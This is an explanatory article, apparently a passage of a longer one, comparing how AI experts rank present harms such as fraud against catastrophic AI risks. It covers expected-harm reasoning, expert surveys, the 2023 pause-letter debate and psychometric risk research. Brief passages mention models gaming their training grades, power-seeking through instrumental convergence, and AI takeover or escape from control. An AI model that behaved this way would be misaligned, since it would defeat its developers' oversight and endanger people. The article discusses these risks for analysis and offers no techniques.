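# How AI experts weigh immediate harms against catastrophic risks

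## What ranking AI risks involves

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which deserve attention first. Some start with immediate harms, such as fraud, biased decisions and false information, which AI systems already in use cause or contribute to. Others start with catastrophic risks, meaning the chance of an event with very large losses, such as an attack with a pathogen designed with AI's help or an AI system escaping its operators' control. The most extreme of these is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The order matters because governments, companies and research funders have limited money and staff. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generative AI, describes a field that by 2023 had split into two often opposing camps, an "AI-Ethics community" that worked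 mainly on immediate impacts and an "AI-Safety community" that worked mainly on existential threats, though some of their concerns overlapped.

In 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. No comparable data exist for AI-assisted attacks that kill a million people, because nobody has carried one out. Anyone estimating the probability of such an attack has to rely on tests of the models, the history of other weapons and guesses about attackers.

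Two experts can accept all of this and still rank the two dangers in opposite order. One reasons that fraud is certain, has identifiable victims, and can be reduced by known remedies. The other reasons that even a small probability of a million deaths outweighs any plausible total harm from fraud. They disagree about a probability that nobody has measured, and quite possibly also about what "rank" means.

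### Expected harm and two invented hazards

The usual way to put a frequent small loss and a rare huge one on the same scale is expected harm: the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity, for a stated period and unit. With p for the probability of an outcome and d for the damage it does,

expected harm = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

which is the formula that TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives for the expected value of damage.

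In a hypothetical comparison, hazard A kills 2,000 people every year, while hazard B has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 10 million people and otherwise kills nobody. B's expected toll is 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 deaths a year, five times A's. Yet over 30 years, A will kill 60,000 people, while B has a 97% chance (0.999^30) of killing none. If B didn't occur, anyone who had called A the greater danger would seem to have been right, even though B was unlikely to occur in that time whether or not they were.

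The ranking depends on B's yearly probability. B's expected toll equals A's when that probability is 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.02%; below that, A ranks first. Suppose the best anyone can do is to place the probability between 0.01% and 1%. B's expected toll is then between 1,000 deaths a year, half of A's, and 100,000, fifty times A's, so two careful experts at opposite ends of the range will rank the hazards in opposite orders. An expert who gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% should use their average, 0.37%, which yields 37,000 expected deaths a year, nearly all of them from the 1% estimate. Doubt about B's probability is therefore a poor reason to ignore B, but it makes the result depend mostly on the highest estimate anyone takes seriously.

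A few years of death counts would establish A's toll, but waiting for evidence helps very little in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Thirty years without one are 99.7% likely if the annual chance is 0.01% and 74% likely if it is 1%, so they should shift the odds toward the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.35.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which specialists answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Their panel gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. The researchers note that forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap comes from the threshold for "catastrophic". The Delphi study set it at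 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions, while one tournament they cite required 800 million deaths.

Immediate harms are uncertain too, though less so than catastrophic risks. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI says its count of AI-related losses may be too low. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud for the same year at $6.3 billion, which is seven times the FBI's figure.

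Some risk analysts object to reducing a risk to a single number. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the definition "risk is probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. They defined risk as a list of triplets (what can happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be) and drew it as a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. A's curve is flat at 100% out to 2,000 deaths, then drops to zero. B's is flat at 0.1% out to 10 million. The area under each curve is the expected toll, 2,000 for A and 10,000 for B, but the curves are otherwise very different. Kaplan and Garrick also recommended adding an "other" entry to the list, with its own probability, for scenarios nobody has thought of. For a technology as new as AI, that probability could be large.

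Choosing a unit of harm is also difficult, because fraud mostly causes financial losses while an epidemic mostly causes deaths. Saeri and colleagues' scale places 1 million deaths at the same level as $100 billion in losses, which implies a value of $100,000 per death, far below the millions of dollars that US regulators use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

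### What a ranking can rank

When asked which of two risks is "bigger" or "more important", people may interpret the question in several ways. The invented hazards show how much the interpretation matters.

| Basis of the ranking | Question | Hazard A against hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Which is likelier to kill anyone this year? | A first: certain, against 0.1% |
| Severity | Which is worse if it happens? | B first: 10 million deaths, against 2,000 |
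| Expected harm | Which has the larger probability-weighted toll? | B first: 10,000 a year, against 2,000 |
| Personal worry | Which troubles the respondent more? | Either |
| Marginal value | Where would the next unit of effort prevent more harm? | Depends on what effort can achieve |

In the Delphi study, the ranking of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use depended on how experts were asked. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, and this risk came 20th of 24 on the resulting severity scores. It came 8th when they were asked separately to name the three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may have stood out more, or that experts cared about something the severity scale missed. A newspaper could truthfully report either that experts consider overreliance a leading concern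 or that they consider it one of the milder risks.

Public estimates of the probability of "doom" are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame for their estimate, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider existential catastrophe. A ranking of these estimates therefore reflects differences in what experts mean by "doom" as well as in how likely they think it is.

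A hazard's rank also depends on how broad its category is. In *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies written for a US National Research Council committee in the late 1980s, the psychologist Fischhoff observed that grouping can turn a set of minor hazards into a major problem, or the reverse. For example, lead in the environment may seem worth worrying about even if lead solder in tuna cans does not. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both state programmes for autonomous weapons and lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools. If the organisers had split the category in two, each half might have ranked lower.

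### Reasons to depart from expected deaths

An expert who knows the expected tolls of A and B can still put A first without miscalculating. Fischhoff argued that the definition of risk is a question of values, and he used an example from other risk analysts. Over 30 years, coal mines had become much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by deaths per worker. The measures differed because each worker now dug more coal. A government that needs a given amount of coal has reason to prefer deaths per ton, while a union leader has reason to prefer deaths per worker.

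Time horizon is one such choice. Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to 2030, which is near enough for experts to use present trends and long enough for AI capabilities to jump. A hazard that cannot occur before 2035 scores zero on that question, however large it is. A short horizon is defensible where forecasts quickly become unreliable and plans can change later, but it is much harder to defend where safeguards take ten years to build.

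Discounting means giving less weight to harms the later they fall. If A and B could both cause deaths from this year on, discounting doesn't change their order, because it reduces both death tolls by the same proportion. But if B cannot cause deaths for another 30 years while A continues to, any discount rate above about 5.5% a year puts A first. Environmental economists have long disagreed about whether deaths should be discounted at all.

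Tractability, or how far effort can reduce a risk, is probably the most important criterion for deciding where to put money. Suppose $10 million would prevent 5% of A's deaths, or 100 a year, while the same sum would lower B's probability by one part in 200, preventing 50 expected deaths a year. The money should go to A, although B is five times as large. In general, the value of the next unit of effort is the expected harm multiplied by the fraction of it that the effort removes, so B would be the better choice here only if its fraction were more than a fifth of A's. That fraction usually shrinks as the easy measures run out, so money may do more good when spent on a neglected risk, even a smaller one.

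Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising that effort be proportional to expected harm. Under this rule, five sixths of the budget for the invented hazards would go to B, even if nobody knew how to reduce it. The researchers did not ask how easily each risk could be reduced, which they list as a limitation of their study. By contrast, in an older example from Fischhoff, a campaigner may accept that cars will kill far more people than nuclear power but still work only against nuclear power, because she believes she can change the result there.

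Fairness can also change a ranking, because total deaths or dollars lost don't show who bears the harm. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Malek Ash, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of 5,173 US adults about scams of all kinds, whether or not they involved AI. It found that 9% of Hispanic and 8% of Black adults had lost money to a scammer in 2025, compared with 5% of White adults. A $500 loss also does more harm to a household with no savings. Someone who ranks fraud higher for these reasons is making a judgment about what society owes people who are already worse off, which no estimate of expected harm can refute. Fairness can also be a reason to rank catastrophic risks higher, since an epidemic would kill many people who never used AI and had no say in how companies built it.

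### Immediacy and vividness

A harm's immediacy is how soon it occurs, or whether it is already occurring. Its vividness is how easily and concretely someone can picture it, whether or not it has ever happened. Writers on this dispute often conflate the two when they explain experts' priorities psychologically, by saying that people attend to what is in front of them.

Scams are an immediate harm. Some 15 million US adults lost money to one in 2025, and Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates the total at $68 billion. But the median loss was $500, and only 13% of victims reported the scam to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Millions of separate losses like these are hard to picture. An engineered epidemic has not happened, but almost anyone who lived through 2020 can picture one in detail. A person ranking the two might be swayed toward fraud because it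 is already happening and toward the epidemic because it is more vivid, and could end up putting either first.

A risk can also be both immediate and vivid, such as a phone call in the cloned voice of one's grandson. A slow transfer of economic and political power to the owners of AI systems is largely still to come and hard to picture. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts may have found the severity thresholds easier to imagine for security harms than for gradual social change, which could have biased the scores. If so, the bias affected how the experts compared possible catastrophes with one another, and it was unrelated to how immediate those risks were.

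Availability, the tendency to judge an event more probable when examples come to mind easily, can raise the ranking of either immediate harms or catastrophic risks. So can dread, the set of qualities, such as uncontrollability, that make some hazards frightening. A high ranking for a present harm does not show whether availability or dread influenced the experts, or whether they simply judged its expected harm to be large.

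### Who counts as an AI expert

At least four groups are called AI experts. Researchers who publish machine-learning papers know how the systems work, though few of them study epidemics or elections. Safety specialists have spent the most time on loss of control and misuse, and many chose the field because those dangers already worried them. Ethics and governance researchers know the record of discrimination, surveillance and failed regulation, and many of them also chose their field because of existing concerns. Laboratory staff see models before release and often own shares in the company. *Measuring the Machine* attributes the split between the ethics and safety communities to different ideas of what counts as knowledge, with money and competition as contributing causes.

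Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Some of their 272 participants nominated themselves through a public form. For the severity questions, participants rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but it also means that people who had chosen to work on a risk largely determined its score. The researchers acknowledge that such people may have "particularly heightened levels of concern".

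Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many did not know specific concepts from the safety literature. Whether that disqualifies them from judging these risks depends on whether one thinks the concepts are sound.

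The mix of experts on a panel can alone determine which hazard ranks first. If 80% of safety specialists and 30% of ethics researchers rank hazard B above hazard A, then 67.5% of a panel with three safety specialists for every ethics researcher will favour B. If the panel's proportions are reversed, 57.5% will favour A.

AI risk is too broad a subject for any recruitment rule to solve the problem of finding experts. The probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, depends on what models can explain, what a novice can do in a laboratory, who wants to try and how fast health services respond, and hardly anyone is expert in all four. Fischhoff wrote that even the most accomplished scientists are laypeople outside the range of their training. He also separated "expert opinions", which he confined to matters of substantive expertise, from "the opinions of experts", which mix in values.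 An estimate of how often a model gives usable advice on growing a pathogen can be an expert opinion, but a judgement that society should move spending from fraud to epidemics belongs mostly to the second kind. When experts give only their "priorities" in a questionnaire, each answer combines both kinds of opinion in one number.

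## The arguments AI researchers make for each priority

Experts who argue in public give reasons, so readers can separate their factual claims from their value judgements, which a questionnaire answer combines. *Why They Disagree* (2025) does this for well-known commentators on AI by breaking each one's argument into factual, definitional and evaluative premises. Applying this method to the dispute over priorities shows that much of the disagreement is about facts, above all how capable AI systems will become and how soon.

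### The exchange of 2023

The dispute reached the newspapers after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. Its first footnote cited the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell described the dangers of large language models.

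Nine days later those four researchers rejected the letter. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, argues that the harms are real and present, and that they come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. The four supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that mark media as synthetic, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they also objected that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The Future of Life Institute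 answered that it recognised present harms, including discrimination and misinformation, and its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

The people who signed were less united than the headlines suggested. In Communications of the ACM, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec reported on interviews with, or questionnaires from, 37 signatories. Many neither expected a pause nor worried mainly about existential risk. They cited misinformation, job losses and the power of large companies as concerns. A signature is therefore poor evidence of how someone ranks the risks, and surveys are a better guide to how many researchers hold each view.

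In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google and began warning about where the technology was heading. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to current problems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept it short because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and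 Anthropic.

The journal Nature responded with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023), two scholars of existential risk, urged the journal to reconsider, arguing that its editors could not have the expertise to dismiss the danger of an AI doomsday.

### The case for immediate harms

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, set out the case at length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Together with the reply to the pause letter, their article yields roughly this argument:

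- Certainty: AI systems already contribute to wrongful arrests, wage theft, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care.
- Fairness: These harms fall on identifiable people, many of them disadvantaged, who have a strong claim to protection.
- Remedy: Governments can reduce the harms now, by requiring transparency, holding companies accountable and protecting workers.
- Distraction: Talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms, which suits AI companies.
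- Conclusion: Regulators should put immediate harms first.

The claim that immediate harms are more certain than catastrophic ones is empirical, and the leading advocates of work on catastrophic risks accept it. But giving immediate harms priority on that basis also requires either a value judgement, that known victims count for more than probable ones, or a rule that nobody should plan around probabilities they cannot measure. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adopts something like that rule. It puts "observable" and "speculative" risks on separate levels and calls the existential-risk narrative more ideology than science. Yet its observable level includes job losses and the concentration of power, and the most serious claims about both are also forecasts.

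The argument from fairness combines an empirical claim about who suffers with a value judgement about what they are owed. The empirical claim is well supported for some harms, such as the policing of Black and Indigenous families that Bender and Hanna describe. But an engineered epidemic would probably also do the most damage where people are poor and hospitals are weak.

The premise about remedies is probably the strongest, but it needs to be checked for each harm. A police force can easily forbid officers to arrest anyone on the strength of a face-recognition match alone. Stopping criminals abroad from cloning voices is much harder. Where an easy remedy exists, even someone who thinks catastrophic risk is far larger has good reason to use it.

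Bender and Hanna also rely on the claim that language models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and they compare the systems to Magic 8 Balls. If that were right, machines escaping human control would be a fantasy. But the claim has held up poorly. By October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*, AI systems were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for over twenty years. Their case for prioritizing immediate harms still holds without this claim, because a wrongful arrest is just as bad whether or not the software can reason.

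### The distraction claim

Bender has continued to make the distraction argument. The Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her describing companies that say "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. The argument is an empirical claim, and it holds only if concern for one danger reduces concern for another.

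Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They dismiss the idea too quickly, because legislatures have limited time and research councils have limited money. But the claim that one concern crowds out the other still needs evidence from those institutions, since experiments have tested it only on the opinions of ordinary people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, once accepted the claim but has since said he was wrong. He thinks it has failed for policy as well as for public opinion, and he points out that groups campaigning on ethics and on safety have often gained from each other's work, as they did with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

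More money and effort may even go to immediate harms than to catastrophic risks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. The estimate covers only papers, so political leaders could still be talking only about extinction.

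### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor also want governments to concentrate on the harms of AI as people actually use it, though they take the technology seriously enough to compare it to electricity. In a guide to their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society. Developers must turn a model into a product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must adapt. They argue that harm and benefit arise mostly at deployment, so institutions have many chances to intervene, even if AI begins to improve itself.

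Narayanan and Kapoor give one example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in high-stakes work to remain slow.

They then call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but research might find out. The risk from an asteroid that might have hit the Earth was speculative until astronomers had tracked it for longer. They argue that the risk of an AI system destroying humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal is also speculative, while the risk of nuclear war is not. Because there is no set of similar past events and no precise model for AI catastrophes, they regard the published probabilities as personal judgements that are too unreliable to guide policy.

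The last step is the value judgement that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan applied it in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to proposals for restricting which models companies may release. They wrote that such measures act on harms that have not occurred and burden companies that are not directly responsible for them. They also doubt that the measures would work, because the methods for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They would rather spend on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell says their argument implies that new laws against catastrophic harm would be premature.

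The AI Futures Project disputes nearly all of this. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions without waiting for their hospitals to buy AI tools. It also denies that the probability of nuclear war is well grounded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also points to early March 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to prepare for because it had not yet happened.

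The critics have the stronger argument about the definition. Suppose there is a 10% chance that future AI systems will be of a kind that tries to seize power, a 5% chance of catastrophe if they are, and no risk if they are not. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5%, and it counts in an expected-harm calculation the same way as a 0.5% chance drawn from accident records. The definition does identify a case where research is unusually valuable, because research might establish which kind of system to expect before anyone pays for expensive precautions. This helps only if the answer comes before the systems arrive.

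Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is not normal technology* says that this prediction and their one about persuasion have been falsified or soon will be. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. But a team of ten professionals statistically tied with the ten best bots over the summer, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), so the prediction has not been conclusively refuted. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow adoption could be right even if the forecasting prediction fails. They insist that a breakthrough in capability should not count against their thesis, so the relevant evidence is how fast hospitals,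 banks and armies hand decisions over to AI.

### The case for catastrophic risks

Few of the researchers who put catastrophic risks first deny the immediate harms. The Center for AI Safety's press release calls it "crucial" to address them. The argument runs as follows:

- Severity: Advanced AI could cause losses far greater than any harm it causes today.
- Irreversibility: After extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could correct the mistake.
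- Preparation: Safeguards take years to build, so work has to begin before the danger is visible.
- Speed: AI is improving so fast that the dangerous systems may arrive before the safeguards.
- Conclusion: Reducing catastrophic risk should be a leading priority now.

Severity and irreversibility describe what would follow if things went badly wrong. Setting a priority also requires a probability and a view about which errors are worse. On which errors are worse, Price and Connelly argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain to avoid sending home someone with a failing heart, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price and Connelly want AI policy to resemble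 the emergency room. They suggest, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. This limit is hard to apply because nobody knows what corresponds to a flight in AI. It could be a year, a new model or a single use.

The investor Marc Andreessen would put the burden of proof on those who warn of catastrophe. As *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his argument, claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, need extraordinary proof and cannot be falsified. Which side must prove its case is largely a value judgement. Regulators make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and the pause letter likewise asked AI laboratories to show first that their systems are safe.

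A more technical objection concerns the reasons for expecting loss of control. One main reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would find power useful for achieving it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if leading arguments of this kind fail, the case for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, weakens too. Money might then do more good if spent on fighting poverty or disease. This objection does not apply to misuse by people, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen.

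The preparation premise is based on precedent. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, said in the press release that "pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about factories, but not about electricity or computers. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* likewise argues that long-range plans are impractical because the unknowns grow so quickly the further ahead one looks. Both replies assume that the danger is distant, so they depend on the speed premise being false.

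By the autumn of 2026 some prominent researchers thought the danger was very near. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores when developers want them to be helpful, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). He judged current models low-risk, so his estimate is about future systems.

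A 10% chance of losing 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths, or 80 million a year over the decade, which is more than now die each year from all causes. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's 10% figure and thinks effort could lower it even slightly hardly needs longtermism or any unusual values to put catastrophic risk first. At a probability of 0.01%, the expected toll falls to 80,000 deaths a year, and the comparison with immediate harms becomes much closer.

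These are well-informed people's judgements, not measurements. Christiano's can at least be tested. If "high" means about 50%, three years without a takeover would double the odds that a colleague who had said 1% was right rather than Christiano.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the extinction statement published on fast.ai, accused the signatories of inconsistency. It argued that if industry leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. One answer is that preparation can be urgent even when the event is not imminent. Another is that many people have since accepted the conclusion. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures on a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier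 AI companies* (October 2026) urges safety-minded staff to quit. The charge now applies mainly to the heads of AI companies, who signed the extinction statement and continued to develop AI.

### Charges of self-interest

Critics of the extinction statement often suspect its signatories' motives. *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, by the science writer Horgan, summarises Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which treats "doom" as clever advertising because it implies that the product must be very powerful if it might end the world, and that only its makers can be trusted with it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Elon Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part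 in drafting the pause letter and that it was "not about one company". A law professor writing in The Wire Science thinks most signatories of the extinction statement are sincere, but almost certainly motivated by more than technical concerns.

The other side has financial interests too. Bender and Hanna sell a book about AI hype, and Narayanan and Kapoor are writing one about normal technology. DAIR, like the Future of Life Institute, depends on donors. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which stand to gain if governments dismiss catastrophic risk and don't regulate them. But AI companies can also profit from warnings of catastrophe, which make their products seem powerful and may bring licensing rules that hamper smaller rivals.

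An accusation that applies to nearly everyone is no help in deciding who is right. It matters more when an expert asks for trust without giving reasons, such as by stating a probability of extinction or dismissing the idea as science fiction with no supporting argument.

### Attempts to reject the choice

Some researchers think the question is badly posed. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), called the division into two camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between them. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), showed that the labels combine four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, and how distant, certain and extreme its impacts are. Research on extreme harm from existing systems, or on mild harm from future ones, fits neither camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone's point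 is conceptual and hard to dispute. It clarifies what people need to specify before they rank risks, but it doesn't provide a ranking.

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend separating the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk, and they warn that quarreling between the camps could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Whether it would is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the measure. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would expose both biased systems and uncontrolled ones. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may stop an epidemic, but it would not help someone whom an algorithm has refused a mortgage.

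Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in *Two types of AI existential risk*, arguing that immediate harms could lead to catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" risk, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" risk. In the second, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and loss of trust reinforce one another and gradually weaken institutions, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the pause letter also cited, had similarly told Reuters that AI can worsen dangers such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

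If Kasirzadeh is right, spending to counter misinformation also provides some protection against existential catastrophe, and part of the conflict over priorities disappears. The argument depends on harms compounding faster than societies repair them, and societies have often adapted to disruptive technologies. Nobody has a good estimate of either rate, so the probability of an accumulative catastrophe is at least as hard to estimate as that of a decisive one. The argument also cannot show that every present harm deserves more attention, since a scam may badly hurt a household without making the collapse of civilisation any more likely.

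In *AI safety for everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed the mainly peer-reviewed literature on AI safety and found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as making models resist inputs designed to fool them and making them easier to interpret. They argue that equating safety with existential risk drives away researchers who don't share that concern. Their review is good evidence of what safety researchers do, but it doesn't settle whether methods that work on current models will still work on far more capable ones, which Christiano and Hinton doubt.

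Even the researchers whose forecasts for AI differ most support some of the same measures. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agree that AI will behave as a normal technology until much stronger systems appear. Both groups favour transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

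Agreeing on such measures leaves open how to divide the rest of a budget. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* proposes that researchers and policymakers give most of their time to more urgent risks, while making sure they understand the existential threat. That is sensible if the threat is decades away, but on Christiano's timetable, most of the work on it would be unfinished when the danger arrived.

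## Studies in which experts and the public rate hazards

Published arguments show how a few prominent researchers defend their priorities, but not how experts in general decide that one danger is greater than another. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s by asking people to rate long lists of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, and comparing the ratings with death statistics. The common belief that experts judge hazards by the number of deaths while the public reacts to fear comes largely from this research, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

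### How the ratings work

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) introduced the method, which psychologists call the psychometric paradigm. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with nearly the same wording, so its instructions show what the 1978 participants had to do.

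Each participant receives a list of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations, swimming and nuclear power. One group considers the risk of dying from each, ignoring any benefits, while another considers the benefits and ignores the risks. Participants rank the items and then score them. The lowest item gets 10 and an item that seems twice as risky gets 20, with no upper limit. The researchers admit in the instructions that the task is "difficult, if not impossible", but compare it to voting on laws about handguns or nuclear power, when nobody has all the facts either.

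Next, every participant rates all 30 items on nine scales from 1 to 7.

| Quality of the risk | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | People take the risk voluntarily | Involuntary |
| Immediacy | Death or injury is immediate | Delayed |
| Knowledge of those exposed | They know the risk precisely | They do not know it |
| Scientific knowledge | Science knows the risk precisely | Science does not know it |
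| Control | Skill or diligence cannot prevent harm | Skill or diligence can prevent it |
| Newness | New | Old |
| Catastrophic potential | Kills people one at a time | Kills large numbers at once |
| Dread | People can think about it calmly | People have a gut feeling of dread |
| Severity | A mishap is certain not to be fatal | Certain to be fatal |

The last step is statistical. Averaging over participants gives each hazard nine scores, but many of the scores overlap. For example, people tend to see the risks they take voluntarily as well known and controllable too. Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine scales with a few weighted sums,

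factor score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

where each z is a hazard's standardised rating on one scale. The procedure picks the weights w so that a small number of sums reproduces most of the differences between hazards. Two were enough.

Fischhoff and colleagues named the two dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if it could kill many people at once, would probably be fatal and frightens people at a gut level. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood by scientists or by the people exposed to it. In later studies, lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits were also associated with dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who recruited 83 US residents online in 2013, also found two dimensions and almost the same ranking of the 30 hazards. The general pattern therefore seems robust, although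 dread had become more influential, and voluntariness and control contributed more to it than before.

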